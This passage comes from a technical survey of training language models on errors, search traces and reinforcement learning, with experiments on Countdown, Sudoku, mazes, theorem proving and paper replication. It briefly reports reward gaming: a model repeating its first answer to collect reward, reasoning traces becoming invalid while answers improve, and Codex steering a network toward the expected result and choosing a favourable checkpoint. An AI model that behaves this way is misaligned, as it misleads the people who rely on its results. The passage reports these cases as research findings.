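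Kumar and colleagues traced one weakness of imitating corrections to the errors in the training data. The model had made those errors before training, and training changed the mistakes it made. As training on the pairs of errors and corrections continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones.

A programming test shows the gap even more clearly. The model trained by imitation and the one trained with SCoRe scored almost the same at repairing another model's faulty programs, 59.8% and 60.6%. When each model revised its own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points for the imitation-trained model and rose by 12.2 points for the SCoRe model.

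Ordinary RL did not solve the problem either. A model can earn a high reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it, and that is what happened. SCoRe avoids this in two stages. The first rewards a good second answer while a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would write, so the model has to improve by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus,

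α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Fixing a wrong answer earns the bonus, and spoiling a correct one costs the same amount.

Training errors can still be mismatched with a model's own errors even when the two look identical. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on multiplication and on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, using a program to insert errors like the ones the models made. For multiplication, they took 100 of each model's own errors and found that between 95% and 99% of them appeared exactly among 10,000 errors that the program generated at the same point. The words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step followed each inserted error, and the team masked the error itself.

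The training made little or no difference to accuracy on multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised the accuracy of two models by roughly 10 points and left the third unchanged. The models had learned to recognise inserted errors but often missed errors made by a model trained on clean solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the other model's errors. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the other model's errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again.

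Wu and colleagues think the difference lies in the context. A program inserts errors at random, so they usually fall on steps the model would have got right, where its prediction differs from the text. A model's own errors fall where its prediction is wrong, so the same faulty prediction makes the error look correct. This would also explain why the iGSM classifier was right 99% of the time overall but caught only about 60% of real mistakes. Tsui likewise found that models could fix only 4% to 11% of the errors they had left in their own work, even when he presented those errors as someone else's.

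This seems to favour training on the student's own errors, as DAgger does, but LEMMA's results suggest otherwise. When Pan and colleagues used only the student's own errors, with the same number of examples, the student's MATH score fell from 38.3% to 32.1%, almost the same as the 31.8% from training on ordinary correct solutions. They attribute the fall to a lack of variety in the student's errors. The student may learn something about maths from a new kind of mistake by GPT-4o, even one it would never have made itself.

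A model can also learn correction without RL of its own. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fine-tuned two Llama models on 600,000 reasoning examples from a model that had learned through RL. The examples include errors and corrections that arose in that model's own reasoning. Tsui found that the fine-tuned models' blind spots were 84% smaller on average than those of the models they started from.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on their own errors and on corrections that a program had checked. The models got better at predicting the corrections on new questions, but they did not reliably get better at recovering from errors. The test had only 20 to 25 questions for each model, and the models could already answer 86% to 92% of them, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

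## Training on whole searches versus solution paths

In retry data, a correction comes right after each error, which rarely happens in research. A wrong choice can look fine for several steps before the researcher has to return to an earlier decision and try something else. A search trace records the whole process, including every dead end and every return to an earlier point (backtracking). A solution path keeps only the steps that led to the answer. Most experiments comparing the two use puzzles, because a program can write out both versions of a puzzle's solution.

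### One Countdown problem, written both ways

Countdown is a number game from a British television show. The player has to combine a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make a target number. In the version researchers use, the player must use each number exactly once.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a very small example, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. In shortened form, the search trace is:

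```
Numbers 2, 3, 5. Target 10.
2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10.
    3 + 10 = 13. No.
    10 − 3 = 7. No.
Back to 2, 3, 5.
2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6.
    5 + 6 = 11. No.
    6 − 5 = 1. No.
Back to 2, 3, 5.
2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5.
    5 + 5 = 10. Yes.
```

The solution path is:

```
Numbers 2, 3, 5. Target 10.
2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5.
5 + 5 = 10. Yes.
```

The first move makes 10 but leaves the 3 unused, so it doesn't count as a solution. The program that wrote this trace used depth-first search, which follows one choice to its end before it tries the next. A person would probably notice that the three numbers add up to 10 and skip the search. A model that imitates such traces learns to try moves in the program's order, whether or not that order is good.

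The usual version of the game has four numbers. At the first step there are 6 pairs and 4 operations, or 24 choices. There are 12 choices at the second step and 4 at the third, which makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible sequences. A fifth number raises the total to 46,080.

### Stream of Search

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, generated 500,000 four-number problems and ran simple search programs on them. The programs used 12 strategies, some depth-first and others breadth-first (comparing several options at one stage before going deeper). They favoured moves that left numbers adding up to something near the target or one of its factors. These rules of thumb were not very good, and only 285,501 of the searches (57.1%) reached the target. The team kept the failed searches in the training data.

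They then trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch, one on the search traces and the other on solution paths. On new sets of numbers, the search model solved 51.27% of problems and the solution-path model 25.73%, even though the solution-path model was trained on correct solutions to all 500,000 problems.

Both models trained for the same number of steps, but search traces are much longer, so the search model learned from more text. A bigger difference was that the search model got credit in the test if a correct path appeared anywhere in its output, while the solution-path model had to get three operations right in a single attempt. The search model's successful outputs visited about 75 states on average, so some of the doubling in accuracy comes from its having many more tries.

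The search model could also improve on the programs it had copied. Fine-tuning it on its own successful searches raised its accuracy to 55.6%, and RL raised it to 56.5%. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems that the original search had failed to solve, and about 4% of a sample that none of the 12 strategies could solve. Some of the improvement came from better arithmetic, since RL cut the model's arithmetic mistakes from 2.2 to 0.7 per trace.

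### Giving both models the same computation

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, repeated the comparison but gave both models the same amount of computation on each test problem. They trained 17-million-parameter models on Countdown and 38-million-parameter models on hard Sudoku puzzles, which start with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. The backtracking model wrote one long search. The solution-only model used best-of-n, which means it wrote n separate answers and the problem counted as solved if any was correct.

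Equal computation is different from an equal number of tokens. Each new token in a language model draws on all the tokens before it, so the cost of writing T tokens is roughly

aT + bT(T + 1)/2,

where a and b depend on the size of the model. Suppose that one search takes 4,096 tokens and 32 short answers take 128 tokens each. The totals are the same, but the second term is about 32 times larger for the search. For the 17-million-parameter model, this makes the search between 40% and 50% more expensive overall, so the solution-only model can afford well over 32 answers for the same price.

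On 200 new Countdown problems, the solution-only model won at every budget. On 200 new Sudoku puzzles, the backtracking model won at every budget.

The Countdown result is more striking because Qin and colleagues trained the solution-only model on just the 285,000 problems that their search program had solved, while the backtracking model trained on traces from all 500,000. In Stream of Search, the solution-path model trained on more correct solutions but still did worse. The opposite results are more likely due to the number of attempts at test time than to the amount of training data.

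Best-of-n only works with a checker, though. Anyone can check a Countdown answer or a finished Sudoku in seconds. When Qin and colleagues took the most common of the n Countdown answers instead of checking each one, accuracy was about the same as with a single answer. Voting is a poor fit for Countdown because many problems have several correct solutions, but the result still shows how much the solution-only model depended on the checker.

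### Why the backtracking model lost at Countdown

Qin and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the backtracking model copied a poor search strategy. On the problems it solved, it tended to take more wrong paths when the search program had taken more. The solution-only model solved most of its problems within 10 attempts, far fewer than the number of dead ends in the program's searches.

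Results from larger models give better evidence for this explanation. Qin and colleagues trained models with between 3 million and 144 million parameters. On Countdown, the solution-only model improved with size and the backtracking model did not. The search program solved only 57% of Countdown problems, so a model that copied it perfectly would also solve only about 57%, and the 17-million-parameter backtracking model had already reached 51%. The Sudoku program solved about 97% of its puzzles, so the backtracking models had plenty of room to improve, and the larger ones did better.

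The team tried to correct the strategy by training on a mixture of 32 different ones. The model improved and came close to the accuracy of the mixed searches, but it still didn't beat the solution-only model.

The other explanation is that the traces made the model write out steps it could have worked out silently. To test this, Qin and colleagues removed one step from each search, so the model had to look one move ahead without writing it down. At the largest budget, this model solved 124 of the 200 problems, compared with 102 for the original, and was about level with the solution-only model. But the shorter traces also fit more searching into the same 4,096 tokens, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of silent reasoning from the benefit of more room to search.

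Models can backtrack without writing out their reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their internal activations instead of in text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer for several steps, then switched to another. It was more accurate on those questions than on the rest. The switching was not random. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option that most resembled the question, compared with 25% expected by chance.

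### Why it won at Sudoku

A four-number Countdown problem takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells. Qin and colleagues suspected that backtracking becomes more useful as problems get deeper, so they changed the depth of both games.

To make Countdown deeper, the researchers gave the player eight numbers. The first four had to make the fifth, and the last four then had to make the target. The solution-only model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model overtook it. To make Sudoku shallower, they filled in 10 more cells at the start. With 38 million parameters, the backtracking model's lead shrank at every budget, but the result with 17 million was unclear.

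A simple calculation shows why depth could matter. Suppose a problem has two stages, and each try at a stage succeeds one time in ten. An answer written in one go is right one time in a hundred, so independent sampling needs about 100 complete answers. A solver that can tell when it has solved the first stage can keep that result, so it needs about ten tries at each stage, the same work as about ten complete answers. With three stages, independent sampling needs about 1,000 complete answers, while the solver that keeps its progress still does the work of about ten.

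The advantage comes from keeping correct partial work, so it disappears if the solver can't tell whether a stage is finished. In the deeper Countdown game, the solver can tell because the fifth number is a visible goal along the way. In Sudoku, a wrong guess eventually leaves some cell with no possible digit. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes another possible advantage, that a model can learn from its failed attempts and change what it tries next. Independent samples are all drawn from the same distribution, so they can keep repeating the same mistake.

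*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) reports a similar benefit in Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about restacking blocks. A model trained to search and correct itself solved 50.4% of the puzzles, compared with 29.4% for a model trained only on correct solutions. Both averaged about 47 steps per puzzle, so the difference wasn't simply due to taking more steps. The search model did better even though only 14.4% of its backtracks met the paper's strictest standard. In the same project, adding written reasoning to small 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles generally lowered scores.

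### What reinforcement learning changed

Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO, an RL method that scores several answers to the same problem against one another. They used the same problems as before.

RL improved the backtracking model at every budget. At the largest budget, the model solved nearly 70% of the test problems, compared with 57% for the search program. Its searches also became less like the program's. Imitating the program had limited the model to a mediocre strategy, and RL let it find a better one.

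RL improved the solution-only model in a different way, by making its occasional successes reliable. The model then solved a little over 40% of the problems with a single answer, but it could already solve all of these before RL if it had up to 64 tries. RL also made its answers much more alike, so extra samples helped far less than before.

After RL, the backtracking model performed about as well as the solution-only model had with best-of-n before RL. Search traces therefore seem more useful as preparation for RL than as examples to imitate for their own sake, a possibility that later work on models' reasoning habits has explored. Qin and colleagues ran the RL experiment only on Countdown, so it is unclear whether RL would have changed the two Sudoku models in the same way.

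### Better searches to copy

If a poor search strategy limits the model, training it on better searches should help. Moon, Park and Song (2024) tested this in *Guided Stream of Search*, using Countdown and a model already trained on search traces. They took one of the model's failed searches, replaced a wrong move with the correct one, and deleted everything after it. The model continued from there. They repeated this until the search contained all the correct intermediate steps, then fine-tuned the model on the searches that succeeded.

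After RL, this model solved 74.8% of the test problems, while the ordinary Stream of Search model solved 65.1% after the same kind of RL. When Moon and colleagues gave the ordinary model an extra reward for reaching each correct intermediate step, its accuracy rose only to 66.0%. It mattered that the correct steps appeared inside a realistic search, since access to them alone was not enough.

The dead ends before each correct step were useful here. A trace that began with the correct steps was more likely to succeed, but the model gave it a much lower probability, and Moon and colleagues worried that training on such unfamiliar text would damage the model's ability to search. They got the best results by varying the number of failed moves before the correct one. More recently, *ChainSearch* (2026) built its Countdown traces with a search program that uses human players' strategies instead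 of trying everything.

### Failed attempts in theorem proving

An, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learn from Failure*, moved a little closer to research by training a model to prove theorems. They used a strict form of elementary logic and checked each step with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. To prove "p or q" from p, for example, the model has to choose which side to prove. If it chooses q, it gets stuck and has to go back and choose p, but a normal proof shows only the choice of p.

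The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on proofs of 109,887 theorems, with and without the failed attempts. They tested it on 1,000 theorems with longer proofs than any in the training set:

| Training data | What handled backtracking | Theorems proved | Calls to Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | Nothing | 59.3% | – |
| Correct proofs | A separate search program | 88.4% | 31,101 |
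| Proofs with failed attempts | The model | 88.7% | about 18,000 |
| The same, with failed steps masked | The model | 75.6% | 13,600 |
| Proofs with longer failed attempts | The model | 72.4% | – |

The gap between 88.7% and 59.3% is weaker evidence for keeping failed attempts than it looks, because the model trained on correct proofs could not backtrack and usually stopped at its first dead end. When a separate program did the backtracking, that model did almost as well as the one trained on failures. Training on failed attempts can therefore teach a model to search, but a few lines of ordinary software can sometimes do the same job.

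The model trained on failures needed fewer calls to Lean, but each call probably took more computation because the model had to read its whole history of attempts before every step. The comparison has other flaws, which favor different systems. The 88.4% is the best result from many settings of the search program, all tried on the test theorems, so it overstates that system's performance. The model trained on failures had two proofs of each theorem in its training data, which could have helped it, although An and colleagues found that extra correct proofs did not help the other model.

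Masking lowered performance by 13 points here, which is surprising because leaving the errors out of the loss made almost no difference in the iGSM experiments. The likely reason is that a wrong turn in a search isn't always a mistake. A prover often can't predict which option will work without trying one, so a model that never learns to make uncertain attempts explores less. An and colleagues also think the failed attempts helped by giving the model a fuller view of the problem.

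Longer records of failure made the model worse, which An and colleagues blame on the lower quality of data with too many failed paths. The test also stopped any attempt that ran past 1,500 words, which would penalise a model that had learned to search at length. In a later reflection on the work, Neptune's *Learn From Failure* (2024), the team expected the histories of hard proofs to outgrow what a model can read, so someone would need to find a way to summarise them. They also said failed attempts were hard to collect from mathematicians, who don't usually share them. All the failures in their own dataset came from a search algorithm.

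### Journey learning

After OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) made one of the first attempts to use search traces on ordinary maths problems. In Part 1 of *O1 Replication Journey*, they guessed that o1 had learned from complete explorations, which they called "journey learning" to distinguish it from "shortcut learning", or training on correct solutions alone.

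To compare them, the team built a tree of possible reasoning steps for each problem. A 7-billion-parameter maths model proposed the steps, and o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, marked each one right or wrong and gave a reason. A program then walked through the tree, taking at most one wrong branch at each point on the correct path. Training on the raw records of these walks gave poor results, so the team had GPT-4o rewrite them as smoother prose that kept the errors and corrections.

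Each kind of training used only 327 examples, taken from the same trees. On 500 MATH problems, one version of the student scored 47.0% after journey learning and 38.6% after shortcut learning. Another version, first trained on different solutions, scored 42.8% and 34.8%. Each difference is about 40 problems, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The cause of the difference is less clear. The journey examples were longer, and they included o1-mini's explanations of each error and GPT-4o's rewriting. The student could have learned as much from these stronger models' explanations as from the dead ends. Since training on the raw records failed, training on unedited laboratory notebooks or debugging logs may fail too.

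Within weeks, the same group reconsidered its approach. In Part 2 of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) called tree search expensive and slow, and found it easier to collect long solutions from o1 itself. They fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of these solutions. It solved 13 of 30 problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition. The first public version of o1, o1-preview, solved 12, and o1-mini solved 21. This is not a direct test against journey learning, because the fine-tuned model and its dataset were much larger than those used in the journey learning experiment.

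Huang and colleagues still trained on errors and corrections, because o1's solutions contain them too, but they stopped building the searches themselves. This made them uneasy. They thought that a student model could never surpass the teacher it copied, and that easy gains would discourage researchers from working out how to produce good searches.

### When a written search helps

Search traces may add little when a task is short and its answers can be checked quickly and reliably, as in a small programming exercise with a full set of tests. A model trained on correct solutions can write many answers and keep one that passes, and a separate program can handle any backtracking.

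The case for a written search is stronger when a task has many stages, partial progress is worth keeping, and each check takes a lot of time or computing power. In the hunt for the SmolLM3 dataloader bug, for example, the engineers tested their final fix on all 48 machines, which they could hardly have done for dozens of independent guesses. If they had made each guess from scratch, they might also have blamed the storage again. Once they had ruled out the hardware, they needed to remember that and move on.

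A model that copied a search record would still pick up its inefficient steps. On Countdown, RL corrected bad habits the model had learned from its training data, but it needed a reliable score for every attempt. Best-of-n needs a checker each time somebody uses the model, whereas RL needs one only during training. If neither method is available, the model has only the search strategy it copied, so the quality of the original record matters most.

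## Learning from failures the model produces itself

When a program can score every attempt, an agent may not need records of anyone else's failures. It can make its own mistakes in an environment and learn from the scores through reinforcement learning (RL). These are the mistakes it is prone to, and nobody has to collect or edit a record of them. RL is therefore the strongest alternative to training on process records.

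### One round with eight attempts

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Qin and colleagues used on their Countdown models, compares several attempts at the same task. The model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward r. The weight of answer i, which researchers call its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

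Suppose an agent tries eight times to fix a bug, and two of the attempts pass the tests. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. The weights add up to +3.46 for the two successes and −3.46 for the six failures. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. Another common formula gives +1.62 and −0.54.

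To a first approximation, training then lowers

L = − Σ Aᵢ log p(answer i).

GRPO's basic loss is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss with a different multiplier. Loss masking can only leave a token out of the loss, but GRPO's multiplier can also be negative, which makes failed attempts less likely. The full method also limits how much one update can change the model, and usually penalises the model for drifting far from an earlier version.

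The failures get negative weights, but they also raise the weight of each success by showing that the task is hard. If all eight attempts had succeeded, every weight would be zero. If only one had succeeded, it would get +2.65 and each failure −0.38. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly.

However, one score covers the whole attempt. If the agent finds the right file and then writes a bad patch, GRPO makes both steps less likely. Useful steps become more likely over time only because they appear more often in successes than in failures, and that difference can take many attempts to show. After a single attempt, a written record can show what went wrong.

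### Checking and revision without examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case of a model learning from its own failures. DeepSeek started with the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, without any supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning before its answer but gave no examples of how to reason. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

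The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME competition. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one answer, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote "Wait" three times, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and went back to the start. Some of the growth depended on the limit on answer length, since accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled that limit late in training.

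DeepSeek had skipped the examples because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning and trained the model on them before RL.

R1-Zero shows that checking and revision can increase during RL without example traces, but its base model had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people correct themselves, so it doesn't show that these behaviors can develop from nothing. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites work that found self-reflection at "epoch 0", before RL had changed the model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that different base models followed distinct patterns during this kind of training.

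Longer answers are weak evidence too. Some versions of GRPO divide each answer's weight by its length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens gets. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this bias, which can make incorrect answers progressively longer, and proposes a version of GRPO without it.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) poses a more serious challenge. Models trained with RL solved more problems than their base models when each had one try at a problem, but fewer when each had many tries. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the RL-trained models used, so RL seemed to make existing solutions more reliable without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

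But more tries also give a model more chances to guess correctly. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its base if it uses a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. If RL does mostly strengthen abilities the base model already has, process records could be most useful before RL begins.

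### Preparing a weaker model for RL

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested that possibility in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They gave two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same RL training on Countdown. Both started with low scores. Qwen improved sharply after about 30 steps and reached roughly 60%, while Llama reached only 30%.

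The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen did all four more often than Llama. To find out whether this caused the gap, the researchers fine-tuned the models on Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed chosen combinations of the habits. After RL, Llama models that had seen examples with backtracking did about as well as Qwen or better.

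Longer answers alone did not have this effect. When the team replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length, Llama still reached only 30–35%. Examples that all ended in wrong answers prepared Llama for RL just as well as examples with correct answers. RL could teach the model to answer correctly, as long as the model already backtracked and checked its results often enough for RL to reward it. When the examples included all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and checking and weakened the other two.

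Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer can still contain sound steps. In Countdown, a player can do every sum correctly, check the result and still miss the target. The examples also came from a stronger model playing the same game, so Llama could have learned useful moves from them along with the habits.

The team's last experiment is closer to a comparison of process records with finished work. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether the text showed the four habits, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions, reasoning and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. Llama matched Qwen after further pretraining on the set with the habits and then RL, but improved little after training on the other set.

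This is unusually good evidence that process text can prepare a model for RL, because both sets of pages were rewritten in the same way and had matched token counts. But the sets may have differed in topic or difficulty, and the only test was Countdown. Checking and backtracking were rare in a sample of 200,000 pages from two mathematical collections, which suggests that ordinary pretraining data could be improved.

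### Does it matter what the mistakes were?

If wrong answers can prepare a model for RL, perhaps only the form of a record matters. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this by damaging reasoning traces in different ways. They used 4,618 traces that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, had written for maths problems, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version. Average accuracy on four maths tests was:

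| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |
| Reasoning removed, final solution kept | 49.5% |

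The small differences near the top mean little, because most of the gap between correct and wrong answers comes from three questions on the 30-question AIME. The losses from shuffling and replacing steps are much larger. The model trained on shuffled steps copied the wording of revision without learning when to revise. It began over 92% of its answers with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before it had written anything to reconsider.

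The last row is the closest to training on finished work alone, because it keeps the worked solution and removes the exploration before it. Accuracy was almost 17 points lower than with the full traces. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that examples of errors and dead ends matter. But the deletion also removed all the other reasoning, and the model's answers became much shorter. An experiment that cut only the dead ends would test their value better.

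The digit results show how far the content can change. When 70% of the digits are random, each digit still has a 37% chance of being the original (30% left alone, plus a tenth of the other 70%). Each wrong digit has a 7% chance. The original is therefore still the most likely, as the correct steps were in the iGSM experiments. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the model can learn nothing from the numbers. This probably explains why accuracy held up at 70% and collapsed at 100%.

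Many people can make the same mistake in real records, as with the storage diagnosis, so these mistakes are not random in this way. Even though a model can tolerate wrong digits, it may not tolerate a common misconception.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found an even weaker connection between content and results. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The search traces came from A\*, an algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

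f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the remaining horizontal and vertical distance to the goal. Each trace listed the cells in the order A\* considered them, including those that led nowhere. For one version of the data, the team gave every maze the trace from a different maze but kept the correct path as the answer.

On new mazes of the same kind, a model trained only on paths solved 10.0%, one trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%. When the training mazes had loops, accuracy was 89.1% with swapped traces and 56.2% with correct ones. The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid search, even when their answers were right.

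Further RL training with GRPO raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of mazes with loops from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. An outcome reward can therefore improve a model's answers while its written reasoning gets worse, so we shouldn't assume that every "wait" in R1-Zero's output is a real check.

The maze results are hard to reconcile with the maths results. Training on steps from other problems left Li and colleagues' model worse than no training at all, while training on traces from other mazes helped as much as training on correct ones. One difference is that Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems in one trace, whereas each swapped maze trace was a complete search. Valmeekam and colleagues think the consistency of the traces is what matters. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small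 share of the traces and recovered as the share approached 100%.

The conflict remains unresolved. Consistency alone can't be enough, because the placeholder text in the Countdown experiment was perfectly consistent and didn't help Llama. The difference also can't simply be that the maze models were trained from scratch, because Valmeekam and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model.

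Both experiments tested problems that a model can solve from the question alone, without new facts from the trace. A record of the nanosets bug, however, contains a fact about nanosets that a model might not be able to work out. If someone scrambled the names and numbers in that record, a model could still learn to test one cause at a time, but it could no longer learn which dataloader fails in long runs.

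### When each attempt is an experiment

DeepSeek could check R1-Zero's answers in moments, but in research the score may come only after hours of computing. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written research ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns the results. The two tasks were to improve the training of a small language model and to improve GRPO itself as a way of teaching maths to a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

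They then ran RL on Qwen3-30B, using the results as rewards. Each group contained 256 ideas for the maths task and 128 for the language-model task, and running those 128 at once took 1,024 GPUs. Average reward rose on both tasks. On the maths task, the ideas' average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting failed runs as zero. But the best idea in each round did not improve, and a researcher benefits more from one very good idea than from many safe ones.

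The model had learned to repeat itself. In the language-model task, 51 of the 128 ideas in a round were versions of two simple changes at first, and 119 were by the end. The model also spent less time reasoning, probably because long reasoning tended to lead to complicated ideas that failed to run.

The reward scale made this almost inevitable. On the language-model task, the reward was 1 divided by the loss, or 0 if the code failed. The unchanged program had a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307. The best idea from a separate search had a loss of 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. An idea that good would have to run more than 96% of the time to get a higher average reward than a change that always ran and left the loss the same.

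That separate search kept records of earlier attempts and involved no training. In each round, a model read earlier ideas and their results, then either combined the successful ones or proposed something different. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the maths task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the other task, it cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though human experts had reached 2.1 minutes.

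The search also beat best-of-n with the same number of ideas when using GPT-5 on the language-model task, so the records were useful. Si and colleagues suggest that future RL could learn from the full record of each experiment as well as its score. In a preliminary attempt, they tried putting previous records into the RL model's instructions, but they saw no clear gain and stopped early.

### Learning to replicate papers

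Falck, Sabri and colleagues had more success with a different kind of task in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026). Their Replica collection contains 310 tasks from 100 papers. Each task gives an agent a paper with one results figure removed, and the agent has an hour and one-seventh of a GPU to reproduce the result. If the original experiment was too big, the agent has to design a smaller version that tests the same claim.

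No program can mark this work right or wrong, so another AI system judges it. The judge inspects the code, the agent's full record and the original figure, using criteria written for that task. It scores how well the new figure matches the original, whether the experiment supports the claim, how faithfully the agent followed the method, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether it cheated. Later in training, the team averaged three judgements for each attempt.

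Falck and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday from Qwen3.6-27B, using GRPO with eight attempts at each task. Faraday could hand programming work to Codex, OpenAI's much larger coding agent. Training ran for 659 steps of 80 attempts each, or about 53,000 attempts, roughly a hundredth as many as R1-Zero used. Those attempts could still have taken up to 37,000 hours in total.

The training tasks came from machine-learning papers, and the test tasks came from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. On the test tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's. Before RL, the same model with the same tool was the weakest system in the comparison.

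One attempt shows what the training may have taught. When a small network at first failed to learn a timing task, Faraday's coding assistant tried to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped the assistant and found a training method that worked. In the same situation, Codex working alone pushed the network towards the expected result and chose a favourable checkpoint.

The main weakness is that the same judge supplied both the rewards and the final scores. Its rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, although the experts also disagreed with one another. People ranked Faraday above both rivals in 71% of 41 comparisons, but the team had chosen cases in which the judge already gave Faraday a clear lead, so the comparisons can't show which system people would prefer on average.

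A single score per attempt also seems to have provided too little information. In the later stages, the judge gave each turn a share of the credit, and GRPO multiplied the attempt's weight by that share. Giving credit by turn is a form of process supervision, applied here to the agent's own trajectories. When the team removed these shares and continued from a late version of the model, training collapsed after about 50 steps.

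Falck and colleagues also tried to improve Codex with written lessons. Over 24 rounds, Claude read all the earlier attempts and the judge's comments, then rewrote Codex's instructions. The final instructions described specific failures, but the scores hardly changed. This suggests a list of past mistakes may not be enough to change how an agent works. The comparison was uneven, though, because the 24 rounds used only 1,920 attempts.

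Replica weakens the case for process records because it turns finished papers into tasks where an agent can make its own mistakes. It estimates that three large machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 such tasks a year. No leading model has trained on the process behind the original figures, because nobody recorded it.

### What a record can add when success is rare

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt scores zero. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) notes that this is common on hard questions, where most attempts fail. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight contains at least one success only 0.8% of the time. At an hour per attempt, the agent needs about 1,000 hours for each success.

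Suppose that training on process records before RL raised the success rate to 5%. About 34% of groups would then contain a success, so RL would have a success to learn from roughly 40 times as often. The Countdown experiments suggest that this kind of preparation can work, even if some of the examples have incorrect answers. Neither research project compared RL with and without earlier training on process records.

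Partial credit also avoids the problem, because two failed attempts can then get different scores. Replica's judge gives partial credit. But when all the attempts are poor, the differences between their scores may be mostly noise in the judging, and dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies that noise.

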